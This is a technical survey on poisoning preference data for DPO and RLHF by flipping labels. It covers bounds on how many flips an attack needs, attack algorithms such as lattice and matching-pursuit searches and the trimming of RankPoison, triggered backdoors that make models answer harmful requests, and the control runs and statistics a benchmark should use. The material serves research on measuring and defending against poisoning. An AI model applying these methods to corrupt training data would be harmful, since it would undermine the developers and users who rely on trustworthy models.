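The attacker has one vector per preference pair and must find the smallest subset that sums to a given vector. If the sum is a distance $\varepsilon$ from that vector, the trained weights end up within $\varepsilon/m$ of the target weights, where $m$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so a fast method that works for every dataset probably doesn't exist.

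The formulation yields a minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that no answer's list is longer than 1. Two such lists differ by at most 2, so no flip can shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$, and

$$|F| \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, one flip shifts the gradient by at most 0.2, so a target with $\|g^\dagger\| = 20$ takes at least 100 flips. 100 flips are enough only if every shift has the maximum length and points in exactly the right direction. In practice, the shifts point in various directions and partly cancel, so the number needed can be much higher.

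Yang and colleagues sharpen the bound by measuring how well the vectors can line up. Their coherence $\mu$ is the largest overlap in direction between any two of them, from 0 for vectors at right angles to 1 for vectors along the same line. With $B$ for the length of the longest vector, no set of $K$ flips can reach the target if

$$\|g^\dagger\|^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

With $B = 0.2$ and 100 flips, as before, a coherence of 0.1 means the flips cannot reach any target with $\|g^\dagger\|$ above 6.6, while the simple bound rules out only those above 20. But a random subset of the SHP data had a coherence of 0.81, which raises the limit to 18. Two nearly identical pairs are enough to push the coherence close to 1, so on a large dataset this guarantee will rarely be much stronger than the simple bound.

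The formula also seems to contradict an experiment. Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller beta weakens each flip, so an attacker may need more flips to cancel a given $g^\dagger$, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller beta makes models easier to poison. The conflict mostly disappears because $g^\dagger$ also depends on beta, and a smaller beta weakens the correct labels by the same factor as the flips.

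Suppose all pairs have the same feature difference, there is no extra penalty, and the attacker wants the log ratios of the rejected answers to end up 20 higher than those of the chosen ones. At $\beta=0.1$, this is an implicit reward gap of −2, and the attacker has to flip 88 percent of the pairs. At $\beta=0.05$, the gap is −1, and flipping 73 percent is enough. The same change in the policy takes fewer flips when $\beta$ is smaller, as in the experiment.

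### Why the DPO score still helps

If the shift from a flip doesn't depend on the pair's score at the time, selecting by score might seem pointless. But the shift is constant over the course of training, not the same for every pair. In a log-linear policy, the DPO score under the clean policy is

$$s_i = v_i \cdot (\theta_{\mathrm{clean}} - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This score is the component of the shift along the direction in which clean training moved the weights. Flipping the highest-scoring pairs therefore gives the strongest available push directly back toward the reference model.

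A small example gives an idea of the saving. Take 1,000 pairs whose vectors all point the same way, 500 of them with length 0.2 and 500 with length 0.05. The attacker wants training to end at the reference model, as if it had learned nothing. There every gap is zero and every correct label pulls with half its vector, for a total of

$$\tfrac12\,(500\times 0.2 + 500\times 0.05) = 62.5.$$

Random flips cancel this only when they cover about half the dataset, or 500 pairs. An attacker who flips the pairs with long vectors, which also have high scores, needs $62.5/0.2$, or 313 flips. Pathmanathan and colleagues report the same kind of reduction for plain flips, from 50 percent when the flips are random to 25 percent when they are selected.

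The identity may also explain the weak results of gradient projection. The gradient of a correctly labelled pair is $-\sigma(-s_i)\,v_i$, and the factor $\sigma(-s_i)$ shrinks as the score rises, from 0.12 at a score of 2 to 0.02 at a score of 4. Ranking pairs by this gradient therefore underrates the pairs whose flips affect training most. The gradients of all pairs also largely cancel once a model has nearly finished training, so the direction of their average may be mostly noise. The difference between a pair's gradients with the flipped and the correct label would be a better measure.

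The DPO score suits an attacker who wants to undo what clean training taught. An attacker with a narrower goal, such as making the model praise one company, needs to push training in a different direction, and a high score is weak evidence that a flip does so. The rule also doesn't check the combined effect of the selected flips. A hundred flips that all push along one feature can overshoot on that feature and leave the rest of the target untouched.

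### Two algorithms and an easy test

Yang and colleagues offer two ways to search for a set of flips with the right sum.

The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A) looks for the fewest flips. It uses lattices, which are regular grids of points formed by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few vectors. Fast approximate methods can find the grid point nearest to a given target, but their answer may use one vector three times and another minus once, while a label can only be flipped once or left alone. BAL-A therefore gives each vector an extra coordinate of its own with length $M$. Using a vector once adds $M^2$ to the squared distance and using it twice adds $4M^2$, which discourages repeated use.

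$M$ is hard to choose. If it is too small, multiples may return. If it is too large, the method selects too few flips, and once $M$ exceeds $\|g^\dagger\|$, flipping nothing can look best. Yang and colleagues prove that no single value works for every dataset. In their test on random vectors, one guarantee required $M$ to be at least 1.69 and the other required it to be below 0.68, so both could not hold at once. The method still recovered nearly all the right flips when $M$ was small.

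The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A) starts from a fixed budget and works greedily:

1. Start with the vector still to be reached, which at first is $-g^\dagger$.
2. Among the unflipped pairs, find the one whose vector lies most nearly along the same line.
3. Flip it and subtract its vector from what remains.
4. Repeat until the remainder is small enough or the budget runs out.

The second step ignores sign, so the method can also pick a vector that points the wrong way, which leaves a larger remainder than before. The method is guaranteed to avoid such mistakes only when the coherence is low. For random vectors with a coherence of 0.197, the guarantee covered up to three flips, though the method still worked reasonably well with more. On SHP, the guarantee covered one flip in a random subset of 401 pairs and two in a subset that Yang and colleagues had picked for low coherence. With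 ten flips to find, BMP-A did clearly better on the low-coherence subset.

To compare the two methods, Yang and colleagues took 50 SHP pairs, represented each answer as a 768-number vector from a frozen DistilBERT, and chose seven pairs at random as the correct flips. They set the target to the sum of the vectors for those seven pairs. Both methods found all seven. BAL-A took 0.69 seconds, and BMP-A was about 5,000 times faster. Retraining on the flipped data moved the policy 0.224 away from the clean one. In the other SHP runs, policies trained on the recovered flips were only about 0.012 away from policies trained on the correct flips.

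These tests are easier than a real attack. They used 20 vectors in 64 dimensions, 200 in 200, and 50 or 401 in 768, so there were never more vectors than dimensions. Unless some vectors are linear combinations of others, the linear equations then have exactly one solution, and a standard solver would find the flips without either algorithm. The problem becomes hard when pairs far outnumber features, as they do in real preference datasets. The targets also came from known flips, so a solution always existed. An attacker who starts from a desired policy may have no solution to find.

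The more important result for a benchmark is that the retrained policies changed only slightly even when the algorithms picked many wrong pairs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets, on which different flips can lead to similar weights. Whatever the reason, a low overlap between two lists of flips doesn't mean that the two attacks have different effects. This also applies to the lists that Pathmanathan and colleagues compared across models.

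### The same reward for less

If only the sum of the vectors matters, two sets of flips with the same sum produce the same model. Kusaka and colleagues use this to take the flips chosen by an existing attack and look for a smaller set that would produce the same reward model. In the basic version of their theory, training adjusts only the reward model's final layer, which turns $n$ frozen features into one number.

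Let $d_i$ be the feature difference of pair $i$, and $A$ the original set of flips. For a dataset with one label per pair, the problem is to choose a number $z_i$ between 0 and 1 for every pair so as to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i z_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z_i\, d_i = \sum_{i \in A} d_i.$$

A value of 1 means that a pair's label is flipped, and 0 means that it is not. Values in between would mean that only some of the pair's annotators lie. Allowing these values turns a very hard search into a linear programme, which standard software can solve even for large datasets. The attacker then rounds every value to 0 or 1.

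For example, three pairs with a single feature might have feature differences of 1, 1 and 2. If the original attack flips the first two pairs, flipping only the third gives the same sum with one flip instead of two.

Reducing the number of flips this way requires redundancy in the data. The equation has to hold for each of the $n$ features, so $N$ pairs leave roughly $N-n$ ways to rearrange the flips. In simulated data, Kusaka and colleagues found that attacks needed fewer flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features. They also proved that richer features never reduce the number of flips needed as long as the features stay frozen, because richer features add conditions for the attacker to meet.

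Their lower bound on the cost uses the part of the attack that training can detect. Write the original attack as a list $a$ with a 1 for each flipped pair and a 0 for the rest. Some changes to this list leave the sum of the $d_i$ untouched, and a projection $P$ removes them. The number of flips is then at least

$$\frac{\|Pa\|_2^2}{\max_i |(Pa)_i|}.$$

In the example, $a$ is (1, 1, 0) and $Pa$ is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). The bound is 2/3 divided by 2/3, or one flip.

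The upper bound is less useful because, when every pair has a single label, it usually equals the number of flips in the original attack, which is already known to be enough. In the simulations, the sum of the absolute values in $Pa$ was a good upper estimate when it was below that number, though no theorem guarantees this. The sum was three to four times the lower bound.

### Trimming RankPoison

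Kusaka and colleagues applied their method to RankPoison, Wang and colleagues' attack on answer length, with 5 percent of the pairs flipped. They took the features from each model before preference training, solved the linear programme and then trained the whole model with DPO, so the features could change even though the method assumes they are fixed. The table gives the number of flips before and after trimming, and how much longer the answers were than those of the clean model. Their copy of PKU-SafeRLHF has 73,907 pairs, which differs from the several other sizes reported for the dataset.

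| Dataset and model | Features | Flips, original | Flips, trimmed | Added length, original | Added length, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 3,695 | 3,200 (−13.4%) | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 3,695 | 3,304 (−10.6%) | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 3,695 | 3,392 (−8.2%) | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 8,040 | 5,596 (−30.4%) | 55% | 27% |
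| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 8,040 | 5,644 (−29.8%) | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 8,040 | 6,432 (−20.0%) | 163% | 127% |

The savings follow the theory. They are larger on the larger dataset and smaller for models with more features. There were none on a third dataset, which had fewer pairs than features.

The effect on answer length is less convincing. On HH-RLHF, trimming removed 30 percent of the flips and half the added length for Phi-3.5-mini, and 20 percent of the flips and 22 percent of the added length for Llama-2-13b. An attacker might have done as well by simply dropping a fifth of RankPoison's flips, but Kusaka and colleagues don't report testing this. Some of the differences are also within the margin of error, which was 36 percentage points for the original attack on Llama-2-7b.

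They also do not report whether the trimmed attack still preserves the model's safety. RankPoison's quality filter is meant to preserve it, but the linear programme can replace a harmless flip with one that the filter would have rejected. The two sets of flips evidently trained different models, since on PKU-SafeRLHF the trimmed attack made Llama-2-13b's answers longer than the original attack did. In theory, both sets would produce the same reward model, and the replacements wouldn't matter.

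### How a push moves the trained model

The vector $v_i$ describes how hard a flip pushes, but the same push moves the weights further in a direction where few other pairs resist. For a small change in a label, and with a linear reward model, the trained weights move by approximately

$$-H^{-1} v_i,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Wu and colleagues built an attack on calculations of this kind, alongside the simpler rank-by-distance rules. Their attacker wants a reward model to promote a target answer, or to demote one, such as vaccine information that a chatbot would otherwise give. To judge success during the attack, the attacker counts how many other answers in the dataset the target would beat.

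The attack treats labels as continuous numbers. It computes how the trained reward model would respond to a small change in each label and shifts the labels in the direction that helps the target most. It then adjusts the labels to fit the flip budget and repeats. The obstacle is the size of $H$, which has a row and a column for every weight, or 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Wu and colleagues therefore run the attack on short numerical summaries of the answers, which come from either a reward model trained on clean data or a standard compression method.

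Neither kind of attack was best across all the tests, which covered language-model safety, simulated robots, Atari games and product recommendations. The rank-by-distance rules, which need less computation, often did about as well as the gradient-based attack and occasionally did much better. Estimating the effect on training therefore doesn't guarantee a better choice of flips, perhaps because a neural network's loss has many minima and the attacker doesn't know the random starting point of the victim's training. A benchmark that includes a selection rule requiring heavy computation should also include one that requires little.

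*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) studies an attacker who adds made-up preference pairs instead of flipping existing ones, and derives bounds on how many pairs the attacker needs to reach a target policy. Its results suggest that DPO resists this attack better, relative to RLHF, the further the target policy is from the reference model.

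### From linear models to full-size ones

Part of the identity survives in a neural network. Yang and colleagues show that for any policy with a gradient, a flip shifts the DPO gradient by

$$\beta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

This is exact, but the vector now changes with the weights. An attacker can compute it at the target and look for flips that cancel $g^\dagger$ there. With such flips, training would stay at the target if it got there, but it might never get there, because a neural network's loss can have many other points where training stops. Flips that nearly cancel $g^\dagger$ are also no longer guaranteed to leave the policy close to the target.

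For a reward model with frozen features, flipping a label also shifts the gradient by a constant vector, but without the factor beta. A policy then trains on the reward model's scores, and the theory doesn't cover that stage.

The minimum numbers of flips are therefore not safety guarantees for a full-size model. If the bound for some frozen features is 1,000 flips, an attacker may need far fewer against a model that can change its features. Kusaka and colleagues calculate the worst case, in which the features adapt so completely that the attacker has to match a single number instead of thousands. They consider this too pessimistic, because real training is unlikely to find such features. The minimum for a real model lies somewhere between the results of the two calculations, but they can't be used to determine where.

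The linear approximation should be most accurate when tuning changes a model only slightly, as it does with small learning rates, few epochs or a high beta. It is probably more reliable for ranking flips than for estimating how many are needed. The savings from trimming shrank as the number of features grew, as predicted, and the DPO score, a linear estimate of a flip's usefulness, worked on three real models. But answer lengths after trimming did not match the prediction that equal sums train equal models. Yang and colleagues tested their two algorithms only on log-linear policies, so nobody knows whether flips chosen that way would harm a full-size model more than the same number chosen by DPO score.

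## The clean, random and poisoned runs to compare

A model that misbehaves after training on flipped labels may do so because of the pairs the attacker chose, but it might also have misbehaved after clean training, or whichever labels were flipped. Each control run tests one of these other explanations by differing from the poisoned run in one respect. In the table, $K$ is the flip budget.

| Run | Change to the data | Rival explanation it tests |
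|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | The model would have done this anyway |
| Uniform random | Flip K pairs drawn from the whole training set | Any K flips would do |
| Pool random | Flip K pairs drawn from the attacker's candidates | Ranking the candidates adds nothing |
| Deletion | Remove the attacker's K pairs | The model merely lacks what those pairs teach |
| Trigger only | Add the phrase to the attacker's K prompts and keep the labels | The phrase works without any flips |
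| Poisoned | Flip the attacker's K pairs, with or without the phrase | – |

### How much the choice of pairs matters

Uniform random flips isolate the effect of the number of flips. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on HH-RLHF and flipped pairs either at random or according to answer length. At a flip rate of 10 percent, random flips lowered reward accuracy from 63.3 to 62.3 percent, while length-based flips lowered it to 51.7 percent, close to guessing, so only about one point of the 11.6-point loss comes from the number of flips. With random flips, accuracy was slightly higher at a 20 percent flip rate (62.9 percent) than at 10 percent, probably because of training noise.

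Wang and colleagues compared RankPoison only with pool random flips, which are drawn from the pairs left after RankPoison's first step, where the rejected answer is longer. This comparison isolates the value of the later steps. Measuring the value of the first step would also require uniform random flips.

A rule that ranks the whole dataset, such as selection by DPO score, has no smaller pool of candidates, so its second control could instead draw random pairs with the same distribution of answer lengths as the selected pairs. That would show whether the rule works only because it favours long answers.

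### Lost information and false information

A flip replaces a correct label with a false one. If removing the pair did as much harm as flipping its label, the attack would amount to a loss of data, and a defence that discards suspicious pairs couldn't undo it.

For DPO, the loss function predicts how the two effects compare. Let $t$ be a pair's implicit reward gap under the correct label, and $v$ the vector by which a flip shifts the gradient. Deleting the pair only removes the correct label's contribution, $-\sigma(-t)\,v$, so the two shifts are

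$$\text{deletion: } \sigma(-t)\,v, \qquad \text{flip: } v.$$

At the first training step, every gap is zero and a deletion has half the effect of a flip. At a gap of 2 it has 12 percent of the effect, and at a gap of 4 only 2 percent. Deleting pairs with high DPO scores should therefore matter least, provided that similar pairs remain in the data. If deleting them does serious harm anyway, they probably contain something that the rest of the data lacks.

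No published work seems to compare flipping pairs with deleting the same pairs. The closest work is a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that removes the $K$ pairs whose flips could shift the gradient most. Its analysis separates the error that removal causes even with clean labels from the error that the remaining flips cause. A deletion run measures the first error directly.

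Deletion can also improve a model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that the 20 percent of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse on test data. If a deletion run beats the clean run, the selected pairs were probably hurting the model before the attack, and flipping some of them may have corrected their labels.

Removing pairs also shortens training, because one epoch then has fewer updates. Experimenters can avoid this by leaving the pairs in the data and giving them zero weight in the loss. Every run then uses the same batches in the same order.

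### The trigger without the flips

Even a model that has not been attacked may comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger phrase, as Mistral-7B-Instruct did in BackdoorLLM. Testing the clean model with the phrase reveals this and needs no extra training.

If the attacker picks prompts about one kind of harm, the model may also learn to associate the trigger phrase with that topic, even when the labels are correct. The trigger-only run tests for this. Another run flips the labels of the same pairs without adding the phrase, so the experiment covers neither change, each change alone, and both together. If the phrase alone and the flips alone each have little effect but the combination has a large one, the model has learned a conditional behaviour. *POISONBENCH* includes only the runs with neither change and with both.

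### Settings to hold fixed

Research on image classifiers shows the risk of changing other settings along with the data. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four published attacks and changed one part of each setup at a time. With a more common optimizer and ordinary data augmentation (random crops and mirror images), one attack's success rate fell from 92 to 51 percent and another's from 88 to 19 percent. Even when the poisoned share stayed at 1 percent, success rates changed with the size of the dataset, and two attacks swapped places in the ranking. A benchmark for label flips should therefore fix both the number of flips and the number of pairs.

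For language models, the starting point matters most. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eleven copies of one model on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican survey answers. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on a balanced mixture, brought the copies close to neutral, but DPO on a balanced mixture left them near the leanings they had acquired in the first round. Two DPO runs on identical pairs can therefore produce very different models if the earlier training differed.

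Supervised data can also affect how much results vary between runs. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two sets of supervised examples for a vision-language model, each followed by identical reinforcement learning. Across three runs, accuracy averaged 67.5 percent with one set (standard deviation 1.08 points) and 69.6 percent with the other (0.19 points). The safest procedure is to fine-tune once on clean data, save the model and start every run from that copy.

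Beta or the KL penalty, the learning rate, the number of epochs and the filtering of long answers should also stay the same across runs. Experimenters should choose them on clean data, before seeing any attack results. In RLHF, they also have to fix the prompts for PPO. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reuses its poisoned preference data for PPO, so the policy trains on prompts that contain the trigger. An attack might look weaker if PPO used prompts without the trigger.

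The last setting is decoding. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a test in which random sampling changed a model's decision to refuse or comply on about a quarter of prompts. Greedy decoding, which Wang and colleagues used for their main results, removes this noise. But people often use models with sampling, so a second test should average results over several sampled answers per prompt.

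### Which training stages see the poison

A flipped pair can enter training twice if the chosen answers from the preference data are used for both supervised fine-tuning and the reward model, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did in *Best-of-Venom*. The flip would put the worse answer into the fine-tuning set, and the policy would learn to imitate it before the reward model had scored anything.

Their attack adds pairs instead of flipping them, but it raises the same problem of separating the stages. The added pairs made up 1 percent of the SHP preference data, while the answers taken from them made up 5.1 percent of the fine-tuning data, which has only one answer per prompt. For the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the shares were 4.6 and 2.3 percent. They then ran three rounds of best-of-32 training and counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept rising and reached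 at least 10 percent. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In one successful attack, answers praising a soft-drink company rose from 8 percent after fine-tuning to nearly 100 percent after the third round.

To find out which stage is responsible, experimenters need four versions of the pipeline: poison in neither stage, in fine-tuning only, in the reward model only, and in both. Baumgärtner and colleagues only approximated the two versions with one poisoned stage. For poisoned fine-tuning alone, they had a clean reward model re-rank the poisoned policy's answers, but didn't train the policy on the top-ranked ones. The clean reward model rarely picked the attacker's answers until they made up most of the candidates. After the first round, however, the candidates came from a policy already trained on the poisoned reward model's picks. Only the test straight after fine-tuning therefore matches an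 attacker who can't poison the reward model.

They estimated the effect of poisoning only the reward model by extrapolating from runs with both stages poisoned. They concluded that the attack would probably work only if the clean policy already gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted more than 5.3 percent of the time. They sensibly recommend taking the data for the two stages from different sources, but they didn't retrain a policy to test this.

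*Sequential Data Poisoning* ran the stages separately. Its supervised data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. The attacker added a trigger phrase to some of these requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers, then added the same phrase to some preference pairs in HH-RLHF and flipped their labels. The table shows the results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, after DPO. The counts of altered records assume about 42,500 preference pairs, the size of HH-RLHF's harmlessness subset.

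| Refusals replaced | Preference pairs flipped | Altered records (approx.) | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | Up to 180 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |

In the last two rows, the split attack alters about 30 percent fewer records than the other attack. The paper presents both as using the same total budget of 1.5 percent, but the percentages refer to different sets. The split attack therefore looks more efficient than the paper suggests, although writing a harmful answer gives an attacker more power than flipping a label.

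With PPO, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the preference data had little effect. Models fine-tuned with 2 percent of the refusals replaced answered more than 90 percent of triggered requests before preference training, but almost none after PPO on clean data. Combining the two attacks worked on the larger models but failed on Qwen3 1.7B, even with 10 percent of the preference labels flipped. A test that poisons only the preference data would make PPO look almost immune, but that result would apply only to developers whose fine-tuning data is clean.

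The comparison between DPO and PPO is less certain. The DPO runs used a beta of 0.1 and updated all the weights, while the PPO runs used 0.3 and trained only LoRA adapters. Also, the 2 percent share for the PPO experiments was chosen because it gave the largest separation in scores, so new runs at that setting might show a smaller effect. The paper reports no repeated runs.

The main test in a shared benchmark should poison only the preference data and keep that data separate from the fine-tuning data. Attacks on several stages need their own test, with all four versions and a separate budget for each stage.

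### Sampling error and paired comparison

Even if two models behave identically on average, they will score differently on a limited set of test items. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The chat part of RewardBench has 358 items, so an accuracy of 89 percent has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.89\times0.11/358}$, or about 1.7 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 86 to 92 percent. Pathmanathan and colleagues used 200 prompts. With that many, the standard error is 3.5 points for a rate of 50 percent and 2.1 points for a rate of 10 percent.

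The formula fails when the measured rate is near 0 or 100 percent. For a model that answers all 250 harmful test requests, it gives an error of zero, even though the true rate could be as low as about 98.8 percent. Schwarzschild and colleagues set $p$ to one half whenever there are fewer than five successes or failures, which is cautious but overstates the error.

Testing both models on the same prompts gives a more precise comparison. Suppose a clean model gives harmful answers to 20 of 200 prompts and a poisoned model to 32, a difference of 6 points. If each model had its own set of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 3.3 points, and the 95 percent interval would include zero. Now suppose that the prompts are the same and that both models fail on 16 of them. The poisoned model alone fails on $b=16$ others, and the clean model alone on $c=4$. The standard error becomes

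$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 2.2 \text{ points},$$

and the interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. The prompts on which the models agree no longer add noise.

### Noise from training

These intervals describe two particular models. Training again with a different seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, would produce different models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats such reruns as a control condition, since they show how much results change when the recipe stays the same. Its training variance was about twice the variance from sampling test items. If the same ratio held for the RewardBench example, including training variance would raise the standard error from 1.7 points to 2.9.

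The size of this noise varies a great deal. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five copies of a 1-billion-parameter model differed only in the seed for supervised fine-tuning, and their harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. DPO may be steadier than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments with three seeds on three models, the typical standard deviation on a 100-point scale was 1.2 to 2.3 points when DPO followed fine-tuning and 2.5 to 6.4 points when GRPO did. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which also uses reinforcement learning, one estimated effect changed sign between seeds. None of these experiments tested label-flipping attacks, so a benchmark has to measure the noise in its own clean and poisoned runs.

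Using the same seeds in every condition can remove some of this noise. Cho and colleagues trained with their own method and with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, using three seeds each. SimPO's win rates were 30.4, 30.9 and 33.0 percent. Their method's were 33.9, 34.3 and 35.3 percent, gains of 3.5, 3.5 and 2.3 points. The gains have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, compared with the 1.6 points expected if the runs were independent. Three seeds are too few to be sure of this reduction, but sharing seeds requires no extra compute. Sharing seeds suits label-flipping experiments well because flips leave the size of the dataset unchanged, so clean and poisoned runs can process the pairs in the same order.

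In RLHF, each seed needs a new reward model as well as a new policy. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models with different pretraining seeds often disagreed about unfamiliar answers, and that policies became tuned to the reward model they were trained with. Five PPO runs on one poisoned reward model would miss this variation.

The benchmark should also repeat the selection of flips. Each seed of a random control should flip a new set of pairs, because a single draw may be unusually harmful. A rule that depends on a scoring model can select different flips if the attacker retrains that model, so the benchmark should repeat that training.

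Five seeds are a reasonable minimum. If the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95 percent interval for their average extends 5 points to either side with three seeds, 2.5 with five and 1.4 with ten. *SD-Search* (2026) calls even five seeds a modest sample for reinforcement learning. But more seeds don't make up for a small test set, because every run uses the same prompts. The final interval should account for variation in both seeds and prompts. One way to calculate it is to resample both repeatedly and recalculate the difference each time.

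### The cost of a modest design

A small but complete test of one selection rule without a trigger could use one dataset, two starting models, two flip budgets and five seeds:

| Run | Budgets | Models | Seeds | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Uniform random | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Pool random | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Deletion | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Poisoned | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
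| Total | | | | 90 |

This means 90 runs for DPO. RLHF needs another 90 reward models, and running PPO on all of them would add 90 policies. Limiting PPO to the clean, uniform random and poisoned runs at the larger budget reduces the number of policies to 30, for a total of 210 training runs. BackdoorLLM is about the same size, with more than 200 experiments.

Testing a second selection rule adds 60 DPO runs, since it can reuse the clean and uniform random runs. Testing a triggered version of the first rule adds 40, and half of those use the trigger alone. A group with less computing power could drop one of the two budgets, which cuts the DPO runs from 90 to 50 and keeps all the controls and seeds.

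## Separate measures for the reward and for the policy

Each of these runs produces a policy and an explicit or implicit reward. Reward harm is the change in a measure of the reward between the clean and the poisoned run, and policy harm is the corresponding change in a measure of the generated answers. A benchmark needs several measures of each, because any single one can miss an attack or exaggerate its effect.

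### Four measures of the reward

Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count a tie as half a success. For a set $S$ of correctly labelled pairs,

$$A_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\Big(\mathbf{1}[r(x,y_w)>r(x,y_l)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y_w)=r(x,y_l)]\Big),$$

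where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A model that gives every answer the same reward scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. Because accuracy depends only on the order of two rewards, it allows a fair comparison between reward models whose raw scores have no common zero point.

Targeted accuracy uses the same formula on the kind of pair that the attacker wants to affect. If these pairs make up a share $s$ of the test set, overall accuracy is

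$$A = s\,A_{\text{target}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{rest}}.$$

Suppose the targeted pairs are 5 percent of the test set, and the attack lowers accuracy on them from 90 to 20 percent without affecting the rest. Overall accuracy falls by only $0.05\times 70 = 3.5$ points, which could be mistaken for slight general damage, even though the reward model now scores the wrong answer higher in four out of five targeted pairs. A model that had lost the original preference would be right about 50 percent of the time, so accuracy of 20 percent means this one has learned the opposite preference.

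If a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random, the measured drop in overall accuracy would be only 1.75 points. A test set of 2,000 pairs would also contain only 100 targeted pairs, and an accuracy of 20 percent on those pairs would have a standard error of 4 points. A benchmark should therefore collect extra targeted pairs and exclude them from the overall accuracy figure.

The attacker's goal should determine which pairs count as targeted. For an attack on length, these are the pairs whose better answer is shorter. For a triggered flip, the benchmark should test every pair both with and without the trigger phrase.

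The reward margin is the average of $r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$ over the test pairs. It can reveal a weakened preference before any ranking changes. Subtracting the two rewards removes the arbitrary zero point but not the scale, so Razin, Lin and colleagues divide the margin by the standard deviation of the model's rewards. They report the margin's absolute value, but a test of attacks has to keep the sign, because a reward model that scores rejected responses above preferred ones can also have a large absolute margin.

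The undivided margin is also worth reporting. If an attack halves every reward, the normalised margin stays the same, but PPO with an unchanged $\beta$ behaves as if $\beta$ had doubled, and the policy learns less. This doesn't apply if the training code rescales the rewards first. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can learn very slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model if its likely answers all get nearly equal rewards.

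The last measure is how often the attacker's preferred kind of answer wins, whether or not it is the correct one. For RankPoison, this is the share of test pairs in which the longer answer scores higher. This measure can be misleading because longer answers often also contain more useful information. A cleaner test would compare two versions of the same answer that differ only in the targeted property, such as one with padding and one without.

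### What DPO's implicit reward measures

For DPO, implicit-reward accuracy counts a held-out pair as correct if

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} > \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Beta multiplies both sides, so it cancels. The condition holds if training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, but the policy may still be more likely to write the rejected answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) therefore uses a separate measure, ranking accuracy, which counts a pair as correct if $\pi(y_w\mid x)\ge\pi(y_l\mid x)$.

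The two measures disagree on this made-up pair:

| Log probability | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −60 | −50 |
| After DPO | −58 | −54 |
| Change | +2 | −4 |

The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, with a gap of 0.6 at $\beta=0.1$, but the policy is still about 55 times more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one. The chance that the policy writes either answer word for word is less than one in $10^{23}$, so neither measure shows what it will write.

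Chen and colleagues prove how far training must go to correct such a ranking. Let $c$ be the log of how many times likelier the rejected answer is under the reference model, here 10. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the pair's DPO loss has fallen to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c),$$

which is 0.31 here. The loss starts at 0.69 and is 0.44 after the training in the table. With $c=50$, it would have to fall below 0.007. The same threshold applies to flipped labels. If the reference model strongly favours the correct answer, a flip can reverse the implicit reward long before it reverses the order of the probabilities, so implicit-reward accuracy may exaggerate the harm to the policy.

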